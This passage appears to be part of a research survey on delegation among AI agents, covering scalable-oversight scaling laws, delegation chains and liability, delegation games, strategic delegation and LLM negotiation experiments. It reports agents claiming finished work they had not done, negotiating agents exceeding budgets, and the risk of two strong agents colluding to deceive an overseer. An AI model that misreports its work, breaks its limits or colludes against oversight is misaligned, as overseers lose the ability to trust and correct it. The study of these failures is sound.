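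Shen and colleagues chose tasks that would bring out such conflicts, so we can learn little about ordinary office work from the size of the gap. But their experiment showed that a model can behave well alone and worse in a group, even when every agent serves the same principal and none is trying to do harm. Better training of individual models can apparently fix much of this, but somebody has to test the group to find out whether it has.

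### When the delegatee is stronger

An agent that delegates to a stronger one gets better work but may be unable to judge it. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measures this problem with four games in which an overseer tries to stop another model from achieving its goal. The paper rates the models as chess players are rated, and estimates how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points above the overseer in general ability. Oversight would succeed about half the time in a debate, where the overseer judges between two stronger models, and about one time in ten in the other three games. The rates fall further as the gap widens.

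A 400-point gap is very large. On a similar rating in March 2026, the top four developers' models were within 22 points of one another. An overseer 400 points behind would be more like an old, cheap assistant delegating to one of the newest agents.

One response is to put models of intermediate ability between the weak overseer and the strong model, so that each oversees one only slightly stronger than itself. Every step has to work, so the chances of success multiply. Suppose that skill at the oversight game rises point for point with general ability, and that the game favours overseers enough to give the weak model an even chance against the strong one. Direct oversight then works 50 per cent of the time. With one model halfway between them, each overseer wins 76 per cent of the time, and both win 58 per cent of the time. Adding a second intermediate model lowers this to 56 per cent. If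 the game favours neither side, direct oversight works 9 per cent of the time, and adding a model in the middle reduces this to 6 per cent. Intermediate overseers therefore help only when the task already gives overseers an advantage, and even then a few work better than many.

The estimates for the four games already assume the best number of steps. They also assume that the stronger model is trying to defeat the overseer, so they are probably too pessimistic about honest mistakes. The better result for debate suggests that a weak delegator could use a second strong agent to criticise the first. However, Engels and colleagues warn that two advanced agents might work together to deceive the judge.

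### When the delegator is stronger

A stronger delegator can usually judge the result, but it may misjudge the agent it delegates to. Tomašev and colleagues compare this to an "authority gradient", an aviation term for a gap in experience or rank that stops people from communicating properly. A senior pilot may omit something the junior pilot doesn't know, and the junior pilot may be reluctant to question the instructions. An AI agent that tends to go along with instructions may also fail to question them.

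Errors in estimating workers' reliability compound over several steps. If an orchestrator estimates that its workers are right 95 per cent of the time, it will expect three steps in a row to succeed 86 per cent of the time and may not check them. If the workers are actually right 80 per cent of the time, all three steps will succeed only 51 per cent of the time.

Kim, Gu and colleagues used web research tasks to test where strong and weak models are most useful. With each of the three developers' models, a weak orchestrator with strong workers did better than a strong orchestrator with weak workers. With Anthropic's models, the weak orchestrator and strong workers even beat a group in which every agent was strong, by 42 per cent to 32, but that looks like an exception. The other two developers' groups did worse when they mixed models under an orchestrator, and in a further experiment such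 mixed groups scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than groups made up only of the stronger model. These results come from a single benchmark, but they suggest that a user who can afford only a few strong agents would do better to use them as workers.

### Teams that dilute their expert

Agents can also discuss a problem as equals. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such teams make use of their most knowledgeable member. Four agents held four rounds of discussion, and a majority vote decided the answer.

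In one exercise, teams of agents ranked 15 items by how useful they would be after a crash landing on the Moon. Only one agent in each team received NASA's expert knowledge. The teams' rankings contained 79 per cent more error than the expert's own ranking, and telling the teams who the expert was made no real difference. In one discussion, the expert refused to move a portable heater up the list because spacesuits already control temperature. Another agent said the expert had a point and suggested eighth place as a compromise.

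When a team has one expert, averaging everyone's opinions gives worse results as the team grows. Suppose the expert puts an item in the right place and everybody else puts it four places too high. The average will be wrong by 3 places in a team of four and by 3.5 in a team of eight. But averaging also protects the team from sabotage. If one agent lies by 12 places and the others are right, a team of four is wrong by 3 places and a team of eight by only 1.5. Pappu and colleagues found that larger teams did worse compared with their expert, and that an agent told to sabotage the ranking did little damage.

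The team used small, older models for the ranking exercises. They tested stronger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 100 questions from each of five benchmarks.

| | Team not told who the expert is | Best single model | Team told who the expert is | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MMLU Pro** | 86% | 86.5% | 86% | 91.8% |
| **GPQA Diamond** | 76% | 78% | 83% | 88.8% |
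| **SimpleQA** | 51% | 52% | 60% | 62.3% |
| **Humanity's Last Exam** | 28% | 29% | 36% | 47.5% |
| **MATH-500** | 63% | 73.5% | 75% | 79% |

The paper's table doesn't quite support its headline claim that teams fall short of their best member by 6 to 41 per cent even when they know who the expert is. Those percentages compare teams that didn't know who the expert was with the last column, which shows how a team would do if it always followed whichever member was right. No single model does that well. The uninformed teams were only a point or two behind the best single model on four of the benchmarks, which is within the noise for 100 questions, but they did much worse on MATH-500. Teams that knew who the expert was beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks.

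That last result depended on the researchers telling each team which member had the most expertise on the question. A delegator would rarely know this in advance, especially when new models arrive every few weeks. Still, if Ruth's assistant has good evidence that one agent is the best at reading insurance certificates, it should generally take that agent's answer rather than ask three others to negotiate over it.

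### Who answers for a mistake

Tomašev and colleagues propose that liability should follow the contracts, one link at a time. If the removers drop Ruth's piano and have no insurance, Ruth's assistant would claim from the quote collector, which would then claim from the insurance agent. Neither Ruth nor her assistant would have to pursue an agent they never hired. No one has shown that this works in practice.

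The evidence for such claims would come from the signed reports that agents pass up the chain. A report might include the quality of a subcontractor's result and the amount of computing used to produce it. Together, the reports would form a permanent record of who delegated what to whom.

Compensation may be harder to pass down the chain than blame. Suppose the piano was worth £2,000, and the insurance agent charged 20p for its check and limited its liability to £50. The quote collector would have to pay the remaining £1,950. An agent can pay only with money that belongs to a person or company, so its promise to pay is worth no more than that person's or company's assets.

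Finding the cause of a failure can also be difficult. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tools for testing groups of agents, found that failed runs often finish without any error message. When several language models judged the same failures, they sometimes disagreed about what had gone wrong. Signed reports may not reveal the cause either, since the agents in *Agents of Chaos* sometimes reported that they had finished work when they hadn't.

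A task can also go wrong when no subcontractor is at fault. The quote collector that found a removal slot at six in the morning kept to its contract. If liability follows the contracts, it stays with Ruth's assistant, which failed to pass on her condition about the neighbour. This seems right, because only the assistant had been given that condition. The rule also gives whoever divides up a task a reason to check the combined result as well as the parts.

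In a long chain, each agent may pass on any request that doesn't break an obvious rule. Tomašev and colleagues worry that small misunderstandings will travel far down the chain and that nobody will be clearly responsible at the end. They suggest "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the human for fresh authority. Irreversible actions, such as paying a nonrefundable deposit, would need stricter firebreaks.

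Accepting full liability amounts to selling insurance. If one job in a thousand ends in a £2,000 loss, the guarantee costs £2 a job on average, which is a lot for an agent that charges £5 to collect quotes. The guarantor also needs enough money to pay many claims at once. If thousands of insurance agents run on one model and that model misreads a new kind of certificate, the claims will all arrive in the same week, and customers will bear any losses the guarantor can't cover.

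Going back to the human has a different drawback. People who get too many requests for approval start approving them without reading, so they catch very few mistakes. Tomašev and colleagues also warn against using a person as a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a system they can't really control. They recommend interrupting people only when stakes or uncertainty are high, and then making them stop and think. Ruth shouldn't have to approve every email to a removal firm, but before she pays a deposit, her assistant should tell her that the firm's insurance certificate is missing.

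## When each of many principals has its own agent

All the agents in Ruth's delegation chain work for her, at least indirectly, but Owen's assistant does not. It can disrupt her morning even if no one makes a mistake. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) models this situation as a game in which each principal has one agent and only the agents act.

A delegation game has two sets of payoffs. One describes what each agent is trying to achieve, and the other describes what each outcome is worth to the agent's principal. The agents choose their strategies based on their own payoffs, but their choices also determine the principals' payoffs.

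### Two cars and two routes

In the paper's main example, two self-driving cars each carry a passenger and choose between the autobahn and a road along the beach. The autobahn is worth 6 to a car and the beach road 2. If both cars choose the same route, congestion reduces its value to each car by 3 on the autobahn or 2 on the beach road. The passengers value the journeys differently.

| First car | Second car | Cars' payoffs | Cars' average | Passengers' payoffs | Passengers' average |
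|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Autobahn** | **Autobahn** | 3, 3 | 3 | 2, 3 | 2.5 |
| **Autobahn** | **Beach** | 6, 2 | 4 | 3, 3 | 3 |
| **Beach** | **Autobahn** | 2, 6 | 4 | 4, 6 | 5 |
| **Beach** | **Beach** | 0, 0 | 0 | 3, 0 | 1.5 |

If the second car takes the autobahn, the first gets 3 on the autobahn and 2 on the beach road. If the second car takes the beach road, the first gets 6 on the autobahn and 0 on the beach road. The second car faces the same payoffs, so each car does better on the autobahn whatever the other does. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore for both to take the autobahn, with an average payoff of 3.

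The cars could average 4 if one of them took the beach road. Their ideal average is 6, but they can't reach it because each would need its favourite outcome at the same time, and each wants the autobahn to itself. Better cooperation could therefore raise their average by 1 point, but not by the further 2 needed to reach the ideal.

The passengers have no such conflict. Both most prefer that the first car take the beach road and the second take the autobahn, which gives them an average of 5. They get half of that, partly because the first car's preferences don't reflect its passenger's taste for scenery and partly because both cars crowd onto one road. Sourbut and colleagues call the mismatch in preferences a failure of control and the crowding a failure of cooperation.

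Fixing only one of these isn't enough. Cars that cooperated perfectly could settle on either outcome that gives them an average of 4, but one gives the passengers 5 and the other only 3. If each car instead had its passenger's payoffs, the first could still end up on the autobahn and the second on the beach road. Each passenger would then get 3, and neither car could do better by switching alone.

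### Four measures

Sourbut and colleagues divide both control and cooperation into alignment (whether the parties want the same things) and capability (how good they are at getting them). This gives four measures, each between 0 and 1.

Individual alignment compares an agent's payoffs with its principal's. Adding a constant to someone's payoffs, or multiplying them by a positive number, doesn't change what that person prefers. The method therefore standardises each set of payoffs by subtracting a central value and dividing by their size. If *d* is the distance between the two standardised sets, then

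individual alignment = 1 − *d*/2.

In the car example, the central value is the midpoint between the highest and lowest payoffs, and the size is the largest distance from that midpoint. In the table's order, the first car's payoffs become 0, 1, −1/3 and −1, and its passenger's become −1, 0, 1 and 0. The two sets differ most in the third outcome, by 4/3, so the first car's alignment is 1/3. The second car's payoffs differ from its passenger's by at most 1/3, so its alignment is 5/6.

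Using the largest difference keeps the arithmetic simple, but it can give a score of 0 to preferences that are not exact opposites. In their experiments, Sourbut and colleagues subtracted the average payoff and used straight-line distance, which gives 0 only to exact opposites.

Individual capability is the share of the available gain that an agent secures, given what the others do:

individual capability = (payoff − worst available payoff) / (best available payoff − worst available payoff).

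Suppose one car is on the autobahn and the other joins it nine times out of ten. The second car gets 2.9 on average, out of a possible range of 2 to 3, so its capability is 0.9. Capability is measured against the agent's own goals, so a car can be very good at getting something its passenger doesn't want.

Collective alignment compares each agent with an imaginary one that cares only about the group's total. If *d*ᵢ is agent *i*'s distance from this imaginary agent, and *m*ᵢ is the size of its payoffs, then

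collective alignment = 1 − Σ *m*ᵢ*d*ᵢ / Σ *m*ᵢ.

Agents with more at stake get more weight. The two cars have equal stakes and are each 2/3 away from the imaginary agent, so their collective alignment is 1/3. When collective alignment is 1, all the agents have the same preferences, and the best average they can reach equals the ideal.

Collective capability measures how well agents avoid the losses that selfish play would cause. Let *B* be the best average they can reach and *N* their average in the worst Nash equilibrium. Let *E* be their average in the worst outcome they might settle into, given their individual mistakes. Collective capability is *c* if the agents are sure to average at least

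*E* + *c*(*B* − *N*).

For the cars, *B* is 4 and *N* is 3. Suppose the first car has an individual capability of 0.9 and the second 0.7. The worst outcome they might settle into is still that both take the autobahn, so *E* is also 3. A collective capability of 0.5 then guarantees them an average of 3.5. The definition doesn't specify how they achieve this. They might talk, follow a traffic rule or make binding commitments.

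Sourbut and colleagues prove that the four measures are independent, meaning any one can take any value while the other three stay fixed. So a developer could, in principle, test thoroughly whether an assistant does what its user wants and learn nothing about how well it works with other people's assistants.

### A limit on the principals' loss

The main theorem concerns the gap between the best average the principals could reach and the average they get. It sets an upper limit on this loss:

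loss ≤ (4*K*/*n*) Σ *s*ᵢ(1 − *a*ᵢ) + *r*(*N* − *E*) + *r*(1 − *c*)(*B* − *N*) + *R*.

The first term covers misaligned agents. *n* is the number of principals, *a*ᵢ is the alignment of agent *i*, and *s*ᵢ is the size of its principal's payoffs, so misalignment matters more when the principal has more at stake. *K* is a constant that depends on how one measures distance.

The second term covers individual mistakes, and the third covers the gains from cooperation that the agents fail to secure. Both are measured in the agents' points, so *r* converts them into the principals' points. The right conversion rate may differ from one principal to another, and *R* corrects for this. *R* is zero if the rate is the same for everyone or, for a suitable *r*, if all the agents want the same thing.

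When both cars take the autobahn, *K* is 1, the passengers' stakes are 1 and 3, and the cars' stakes are 3 each. Dividing the passengers' total by the cars' total gives an *r* of 4/6, or 2/3.

| Source of loss | Contribution to the limit |
|---|---|
| **Misaligned cars** | 2.33 |
| **Individual mistakes** | 0 |
| **Failure to cooperate** | 0.67 |
| **Unequal conversion rates** | 0.67 |
| **Total** | 3.67 |

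The passengers lose 2.5, so the limit holds but is fairly loose. A high limit doesn't mean a high loss. If the same misaligned cars happened to settle with the first on the beach road and the second on the autobahn, their passengers would lose nothing. Sourbut and colleagues describe good control and cooperation as both necessary and sufficient for good outcomes. They are sufficient in every game, but necessary only if the principals don't want to rely on luck.

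### How good agents produce bad results

In the quarrel over the lift, Ruth's and Owen's assistants were perfectly aligned with their principals and made no mistakes, yet Ruth and Owen each got 1 instead of 3. The loss can be much larger. Suppose each household gets 0.99 if both are honest and 0.01 if both pad. If only one pads, it gets 1 and the other gets 0. Padding is still the better choice whatever the neighbour does, so both assistants pad, and each household gets 0.01 instead of 0.99.

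This can happen even when agents want almost the same thing. Sourbut and colleagues prove this with a game called the traveller's dilemma. Suppose the removal firm breaks two identical lamps, one Ruth's and one Owen's, and asks each assistant to claim between £2 and £100. The firm pays both households the lower claim, but moves £2 from the household that claimed more to the one that claimed less.

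If both claim £100, both get £100. But an assistant that claims £99 against £100 gets £101, and one that claims £98 against £99 gets £100. This undercutting stops only when both claim £2. Both assistants want the lower claim to be high, and the £2 adjustment is their only conflict. As the number of possible claims grows, the conflict becomes tiny compared with the sums involved and collective alignment approaches 1, but the equilibrium is still for both to make the lowest claim. Two less calculating assistants that claimed £100 would do far better.

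Perfect cooperation solves that problem, but the assistants can still choose an option that is worse for Ruth and Owen overall. Suppose the assistants can agree on one of two timetables for the lift. The first is worth 10 to Ruth and 2 to Owen, and the second is worth 4 to Ruth and 5 to Owen. If we can compare their payoffs at all, the first is better, with a total of 12 against 9. Now suppose Owen's assistant measures everything on a scale three times as large. It is still perfectly aligned with Owen, because it has exactly his preferences. But the assistants' payoffs now total 16 for the first timetable and 19 for the second, so they cooperate perfectly and choose the second.

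The result is Pareto-optimal for Ruth and Owen, but it gives Owen too much weight. Individual alignment can't detect this, because it deliberately ignores the scale of payoffs. In real systems, the weights might come from the instructions that each principal gives or from the rates at which agents trade one good for another, and neither has to be fair. (How to weigh principals is a problem for the theory of voting.)

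Small mistakes can also combine into a large loss. Suppose two neighbours' assistants can each sign up for a shared van, use a discount voucher or do nothing. The van saves each household £100 if both sign up, but a household that signs up alone saves only £1. The voucher saves 90p whatever the neighbour does. Signing up is always best, so two perfect assistants save their households £100 each.

If both choose the voucher, each saves 90p when it could have saved £1, given what the other did. Each has secured 90 per cent of what was available, so its individual capability is 0.9. Together, their choices have cost each household £99.10. Sourbut and colleagues prove that such losses are possible however small the individual mistakes are. They also show that the loss stays small in games where agents that make small mistakes always end up close to a true equilibrium.

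Mistakes can even help. If each car wrongly took the beach road one time in ten, the reduced congestion would raise the cars' average from 3 to 3.15. The theorem's limit does not reflect this benefit because it is based on the worst case.

### Simulations and estimates from observed play

To check the theory, Sourbut and colleagues generated random games with about ten outcomes. They held three of the four measures at 0.9 and varied the fourth, with 25 games at each step. The principals did better on average as each measure rose. Alignment mattered more than capability, probably because coordinating is easy in such small games. Low collective alignment limited the principals' payoffs even when the other three measures were high.

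The pattern was much the same in games with up to 1,000 outcomes, though the theorem's limit became looser. A program worked out which outcomes fitted the chosen scores and averaged the principals' payoffs over them. The simulations support the mathematics, but they provide little evidence about how real agents behave because no AI system played the games.

To use the measures on real agents, an observer has to estimate them from what the agents do. Alignment is the easier one to estimate if the observer knows what each outcome was worth to both agent and principal, because the observer can then compare the two sets of payoffs over the outcomes seen so far. These values are hard to know, since Ruth herself may not know how much she minds a six o'clock start.

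Capability is harder to measure because it depends on what the agents could have done instead. If two assistants always book the lift sensibly, an observer may never see what bad cooperation between them would look like. Observers also need to see the agents acting alone and together, since skill at one doesn't imply skill at the other. If no payoff is negative, dividing the group's lowest average payoff by its highest gives an upper limit on collective capability. For averages ranging from 35 to 40, the limit is 0.875. But if selfish play without mistakes would have produced 30, and 40 is the best the agents could do, their true collective capability is 0.5.

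The model also assumes that each principal has exactly one agent, so it doesn't cover the quote collector and the insurance agent that Ruth's assistant brought in. *ALIGN* (2026) studies the opposite case, in which several agents each propose an answer to one principal. The principal can do better by recruiting more agents if their abilities are comparable. But a misaligned agent that can produce many more candidate answers than the others could undo this benefit by leaving the principal with little choice but to accept a bad one.

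Principals in a delegation game can't act directly either. Ruth can't settle the matter with Owen herself, and she can't choose her assistant's goals in response to his assistant's.

### Gaining from an agent with different goals

An agent whose goals differ from its principal's can be useful even when the principal has no rivals. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) argues that a somewhat misaligned agent may be worth using if it is capable enough, partly because its abilities can give the principal access to better opportunities.

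Principals can also delegate to change how rivals behave, which is called strategic delegation. John Vickers described it in a 1985 economics paper, and Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, worked out what happens when competing owners choose their managers' incentives. An owner who cares only about profit can reward a manager for a mix of profit and sales. The managers then compete, knowing one another's incentives.

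Suppose two firms make the same product. The first unit sells for 30 more than it costs to make, and each extra unit sold by either firm lowers the price by 1. If the firms produce *q*₁ and *q*₂, the first firm's profit is

*q*₁(30 − *q*₁ − *q*₂).

Its best output is (30 − *q*₂)/2, and the same rule applies to the other firm. Both therefore produce 10 and earn 100.

Suppose the first owner tells its manager to treat every unit as if it cost 7.5 less to make, which has the same effect as a reward for sales. The manager's best output becomes (37.5 − *q*₂)/2. The rival knows that the extra output will lower the price, so it cuts back. The first firm ends up producing 15 units and earning 112.5, while the second produces 7.5 and earns 56.25.

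The second owner can do the same. When each owner chooses the best incentive given the other's choice, both tell their managers to treat costs as 6 lower than they are.

| | Outputs | Price above cost | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both managers maximise profit** | 10, 10 | 10 | 100, 100 |
| **Only the first is aggressive** | 15, 7.5 | 7.5 | 112.5, 56.25 |
| **Both are aggressive** | 12, 12 | 6 | 72, 72 |

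This is another prisoner's dilemma, this time between the owners. An owner who went back to ordinary incentives while the other stayed aggressive would earn 64 instead of 72. Customers benefit because they get more of the product at a lower price.

The effect reverses when firms sell slightly different products and compete by setting prices. A firm that commits to a high price encourages its rival to charge more too, so owners discourage their managers from chasing sales. Suppose each firm's unit sales equal 30, minus twice its own markup over cost, plus its rival's markup. If managers simply maximized profit, each firm would set a markup of 10 and earn 200. Under the incentives owners would choose, each would set a markup of about 10.9 and earn 208, leaving customers worse off.

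For the strategy to work, the rival has to know about it. If the first manager had the aggressive incentive but the second firm didn't know and kept producing 10, the first firm would earn only 86, less than if it had done nothing. Fershtman and Judd argue that managers would learn each other's incentives through repeated dealings, and that owners would want them to. Convincing a rival is harder with an AI agent, because its instructions are easy to change and hard for outsiders to inspect. An agent built on a model with a public reputation for stubbornness might be more convincing than one with a secret instruction to be stubborn.

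The strategy also becomes less useful as the number of rivals grows. With two equal firms competing on quantity, each owner would tell its manager to treat costs as 6 lower than they are; with ten, the figure falls to 2.7. Principals are therefore most tempted to use the strategy when a few powerful ones compete, as in a multipolar takeoff with a handful of leading developers.

### Tests with AI agents

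Fershtman and Judd wrote about human managers. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, consider people who use learning programs, such as advertisers whose software bids for them. Each user tells their software what they want, truthfully or not, and makes no other choice. The programs then play the same game many times, each shifting towards whatever would have worked best so far.

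For two firms that compete on quantity, the results match those of Fershtman and Judd exactly, but on a smaller scale. If both users report their costs to the software honestly, each earns 1/36. A user who understates costs earns 1/32 if the other stays honest, but if each reports the cost that is best for itself, both earn 1/50. Multiplying these profits by 3,600 gives the 100, 112.5 and 72 of the earlier example.

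A firm with much lower costs than its rival can drive it out by understating those costs to its software. Suppose the first unit would sell for 30 above the efficient firm's cost but only 20 above its rival's. If both firms report their costs honestly, the efficient firm earns about 178 and its rival about 11. If both choose their reports strategically, the efficient firm understates its costs by 10 and earns 200, while its rival produces nothing. A moderate difference in efficiency can therefore lead to a monopoly even when both firms use equally good software.

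Misreporting doesn't always harm the users as a group. In one of Kolumbus and Nisan's games, each user gets a payoff of 2 when both are honest, but when both misreport, one gets close to 3 and the other close to 4. In another, based on matching pennies, each user has a reason to misreport, but when both do so as well as they can, they get the same payoffs as if both had been honest.

Kolumbus and Nisan also studied auctions in a companion paper. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so a person bidding directly has no reason to lie about what the item is worth. But when learning programs bid repeatedly, users can gain by giving their own program a false value. In a first-price auction, where the winner pays the full bid, users do better by telling their program the truth. Rules that encourage people to be honest may therefore fail when those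 people act through agents.

These are mathematical results about software that follows particular learning rules. In the main paper's one simulation, two programs played a version of matching pennies for 50,000 rounds, and their choices came close to the predicted frequencies. But both programs had honest reports, so the simulation didn't test whether lying helps.

Experiments with people suggest that using an agent can make principals behave better or worse. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, a 2026 review, describes bargaining experiments in which people acted more fairly through a programmed agent than they did in person. One explanation is that they had to decide in advance and couldn't react angrily to an offer. Other studies in the review found that people were more selfish and cheated more when they delegated.

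Nobody appears to have tested strategic delegation with language models by letting rival principals choose their agents' goals. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) comes close. It has language models bargain for firms in a supply chain and compares their deals with game-theoretic predictions to see whether an agent creates value, gives it to the other side or wastes it through delay. But it fixes each agent's objective, so the comparison measures individual capability, not whether a firm would gain by giving its agent a different objective.

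Strategic delegation also requires an agent to pursue the goal it is given, which a language model may not do. A learning program maximises whatever measure its user chooses, but a language model told to care only about sales might still hold back because it infers that its user would regret the losses. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (2026) analyses a principal's reasons to be honest with its agent without assuming that the agent is loyal, and finds a tension among binding limits on the agent, the agent's capability and the principal's truthfulness. If agents depart from their instructions in this way, neither a principal who lies to its own agent nor a rival who reads the instructions can be sure what the agent will do.

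## Bargaining and commitment between agents of unequal power

Ruth's and Owen's assistants can avoid padded bookings by bargaining first. If both keep their word, each household gets 3 instead of 1. Each side's gain from a bargain depends on what it would have without one, and whether the bargain lasts depends on what either side could gain by breaking it later.

### The disagreement point

Suppose Ruth and Owen could save £100 in total by sharing one large van instead of hiring two. Their assistants have to agree on how to divide the saving. If they fail, each household hires its own van and saves £0, which is its disagreement point.

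The solution the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 is the split that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their disagreement points. If Ruth gets £*x* and Owen gets £(100 − *x*), the product is *x*(100 − *x*), which is largest when each gets £50.

Now suppose a third neighbour offers to share a van with Owen, which would save him £40. The product becomes *x*(100 − *x* − 40), which is largest when Ruth gets £30. Owen gets £70, which is the £40 he could have had anyway plus half of the remaining £60. Ruth would get £50 again if she talked the neighbour out of the offer. Bargainers can therefore gain by damaging the other side's alternatives as well as by improving their own.

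Nash proved that his solution is the only one with all four of these properties: it is Pareto-optimal, it treats identical parties identically, removing an unchosen option doesn't change it, and it doesn't depend on the scale each side uses to measure its payoffs. The last property means that Owen's assistant can't gain by using a larger scale, as it did when the two assistants chose a timetable for the lift. Tripling one side's gains triples every product, so the same split still has the largest product.

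Attitudes to risk do affect the split. If Ruth's payoff grows with the square root of the money she receives, because she prefers a certain gain to a gamble, the original £100 splits into about £33 for her and £67 for Owen. An assistant that is very cautious on its principal's behalf may therefore get worse deals.

Nash's solution leaves out the process of bargaining. In *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) studied bargainers who take turns making offers. They agree either because delay makes a deal worth less to them or because the talks might break down. As either pressure becomes very small, the result approaches Nash's solution, provided the modeller chooses the right disagreement point.

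Owen's share depends on this choice. If the talks might collapse and leave him with the neighbour's van, his £40 is the right disagreement point and he gets £70. If delay is the only pressure, his threat to leave for £40 isn't credible, because he could get £50 by continuing to bargain. The split then remains equal, and the neighbour's offer would help him only if it were worth more than £50.

### What a weaker negotiator loses

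Nash's solution assumes that both parties bargain equally well. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the parties don't, using nine language models. In each test, one agent tried to sell a real product, such as a phone, a car or a house, and another tried to buy it. Both received the retail price, but only the seller received the wholesale cost and only the buyer received a budget. Each pair of models bargained over 50 products at five budgets, with up to 30 rounds per negotiation.

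Zhu and colleagues measured the disadvantage of using a weak agent by treating DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and comparing 39 cases in which all the pairs below reached a deal.

| Buyer | Seller | Average discount from retail | Average price, compared with two strong agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-R1** | **DeepSeek-R1** | 6.1% | (baseline) |
| **GPT-3.5** | **DeepSeek-R1** | 3.0% | 2% higher |
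| **Qwen2.5-7B** | **DeepSeek-R1** | 3.1% | 2% higher |
| **Qwen2.5-14B** | **DeepSeek-R1** | 5.1% | 1% higher |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | **GPT-3.5** | 17.4% | 14% lower |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | **Qwen2.5-7B** | 13.1% | 8% lower |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | **Qwen2.5-14B** | 11.3% | 7% lower |

Weak sellers lost much more than weak buyers. One reason is that two strong agents agreed on a discount of only 6 per cent, so even a buyer that paid the full retail price would not have lost much. Zhu and colleagues describe the lower prices as a fall in what sellers earn, but profit would fall by a larger percentage. A seller that pays £80 for something and sells it for £93 instead of £100 loses 7 per cent of its revenue and 35 per cent of its profit. The average prices are over a million dollars, so the last column mostly reflects houses.

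Some agents also broke their instructions. Qwen2.5-7B went over its budget in about 12 per cent of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6 per cent. But the best overall negotiator, o3, also overspent in nearly 3 per cent of cases, and GPT-4o-mini, which wasn't one of the best negotiators, kept to its budget best. Some buyers revealed a generous budget when the seller asked, then paid more than the retail price.

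These buyers and sellers could deal only with each other. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is an open-source simulation that covers more of a real market. Agents acting for customers search for businesses, ask them questions, negotiate and pay. Researchers can use it to measure how much the agents' principals gain and how easily other parties can manipulate the agents.

In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees took part in the company's *Project Deal* (2026). Each told Claude which belongings they wanted to sell and what they wanted to buy, and received a budget of $100. Their agents then traded for a week without consulting them. In the run whose deals were binding, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods afterwards.

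Anthropic ran the market four times. In two of the runs, including the real one, everyone had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had a 50 per cent chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each gap was about an eighth of the average price, which was about $20. In one case, the same buyer paid the same seller $65 for a broken bicycle when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was.

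Better bargaining may not fully explain Opus's higher prices. When Opus sold a lab-grown ruby, it asked for $60 and several interested buyers bid it up to $65. Haiku asked for $40 and accepted $35. Competing buyers give a seller a better disagreement point, so an agent can gain by finding more buyers. Anthropic also notes that the estimates may be too high if Opus agents found better opportunities.

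The users of the weaker model didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant a deal was fair to both sides, people rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. They were slightly more satisfied with Opus, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's.

This last comparison is weak evidence that people can't tell the difference. Even if two thirds of all users preferred Opus, a test with 28 people would fail to detect that preference more often than not. The similar fairness ratings are more persuasive, but the participants were volunteers trading cheap items with colleagues, and people might examine a deal more closely when more money is at stake, as when buying a house.

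Telling an agent to bargain aggressively didn't help much either. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from their higher asking prices, and aggressive buyers didn't pay less. So a user with a weak agent probably can't compensate for its weakness with better instructions.

### When power is about to shift

In these experiments, the weaker side got a worse deal. When the balance of power is changing quickly, the two sides may not reach a deal, even if both understand the situation perfectly and would lose from a conflict. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) showed this for states, and the argument also applies to developers or AI agents that no higher authority can control.

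Suppose A and B share a data centre that produces one unit of computing this year and one unit next year. Either can start a conflict, and the winner takes everything from then on. Conflict destroys a tenth of every unit. A would win with probability 0.8 this year but only 0.2 next year, because B is improving faster.

If A fights now, it can expect 0.8 × 0.9 × 2 = 1.44 units. If it waits, B can give it at most the whole unit this year. Next year, A could expect only 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 from fighting, so B has no reason to concede more than that.

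| | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| **A fights now** | 1.44 | 0.36 |
| **A waits and B concedes as much as it can** | 1.18 | 0.82 |
| **A split that both prefer to conflict** | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The last row would require A to take all of this year's unit and half of next year's. B would agree to this today, because 0.5 is more than 0.36. But A knows that next year B could keep 0.82 without a fight, so A fights now, and both end up with less than they could have had.

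*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) considers a version in which the declining side makes the offers. A could then ask for 0.28 next year, since B would get only 0.72 by fighting. Waiting would be worth 1.28 to A, still less than 1.44.

Powell's general rule compares how much the rising side's expected gain from conflict will increase with how much both sides together would save by avoiding conflict now. B could get 0.36 by fighting this year and 0.72 by fighting next year, an increase of 0.36. Avoiding conflict saves only 0.2, so peace fails. If A's chance of winning fell only to 0.5, A could get 1.45 by waiting, just enough to keep the peace.

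The necessary shift can be much smaller when there is more at stake in the future. In Powell's version without a final year, if conflict destroys a tenth of everything and both sides are patient enough, a single shift of just over 11 percentage points is enough. The self-accelerating growth model described earlier can produce a shift that large. While the leader grows from 10 to 100, the laggard grows from 4.7 to 8.3. If the laggard's chance of winning equals its share of their combined capability, that chance falls from 32 per cent to 8 per cent. The laggard might attack before this happens, even though it would probably lose, because its chances would be much worse later.

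Fearon points out that the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't fear an attack. Better knowledge of the rival's intentions wouldn't solve this, since the declining side already knows exactly what its rival wants.

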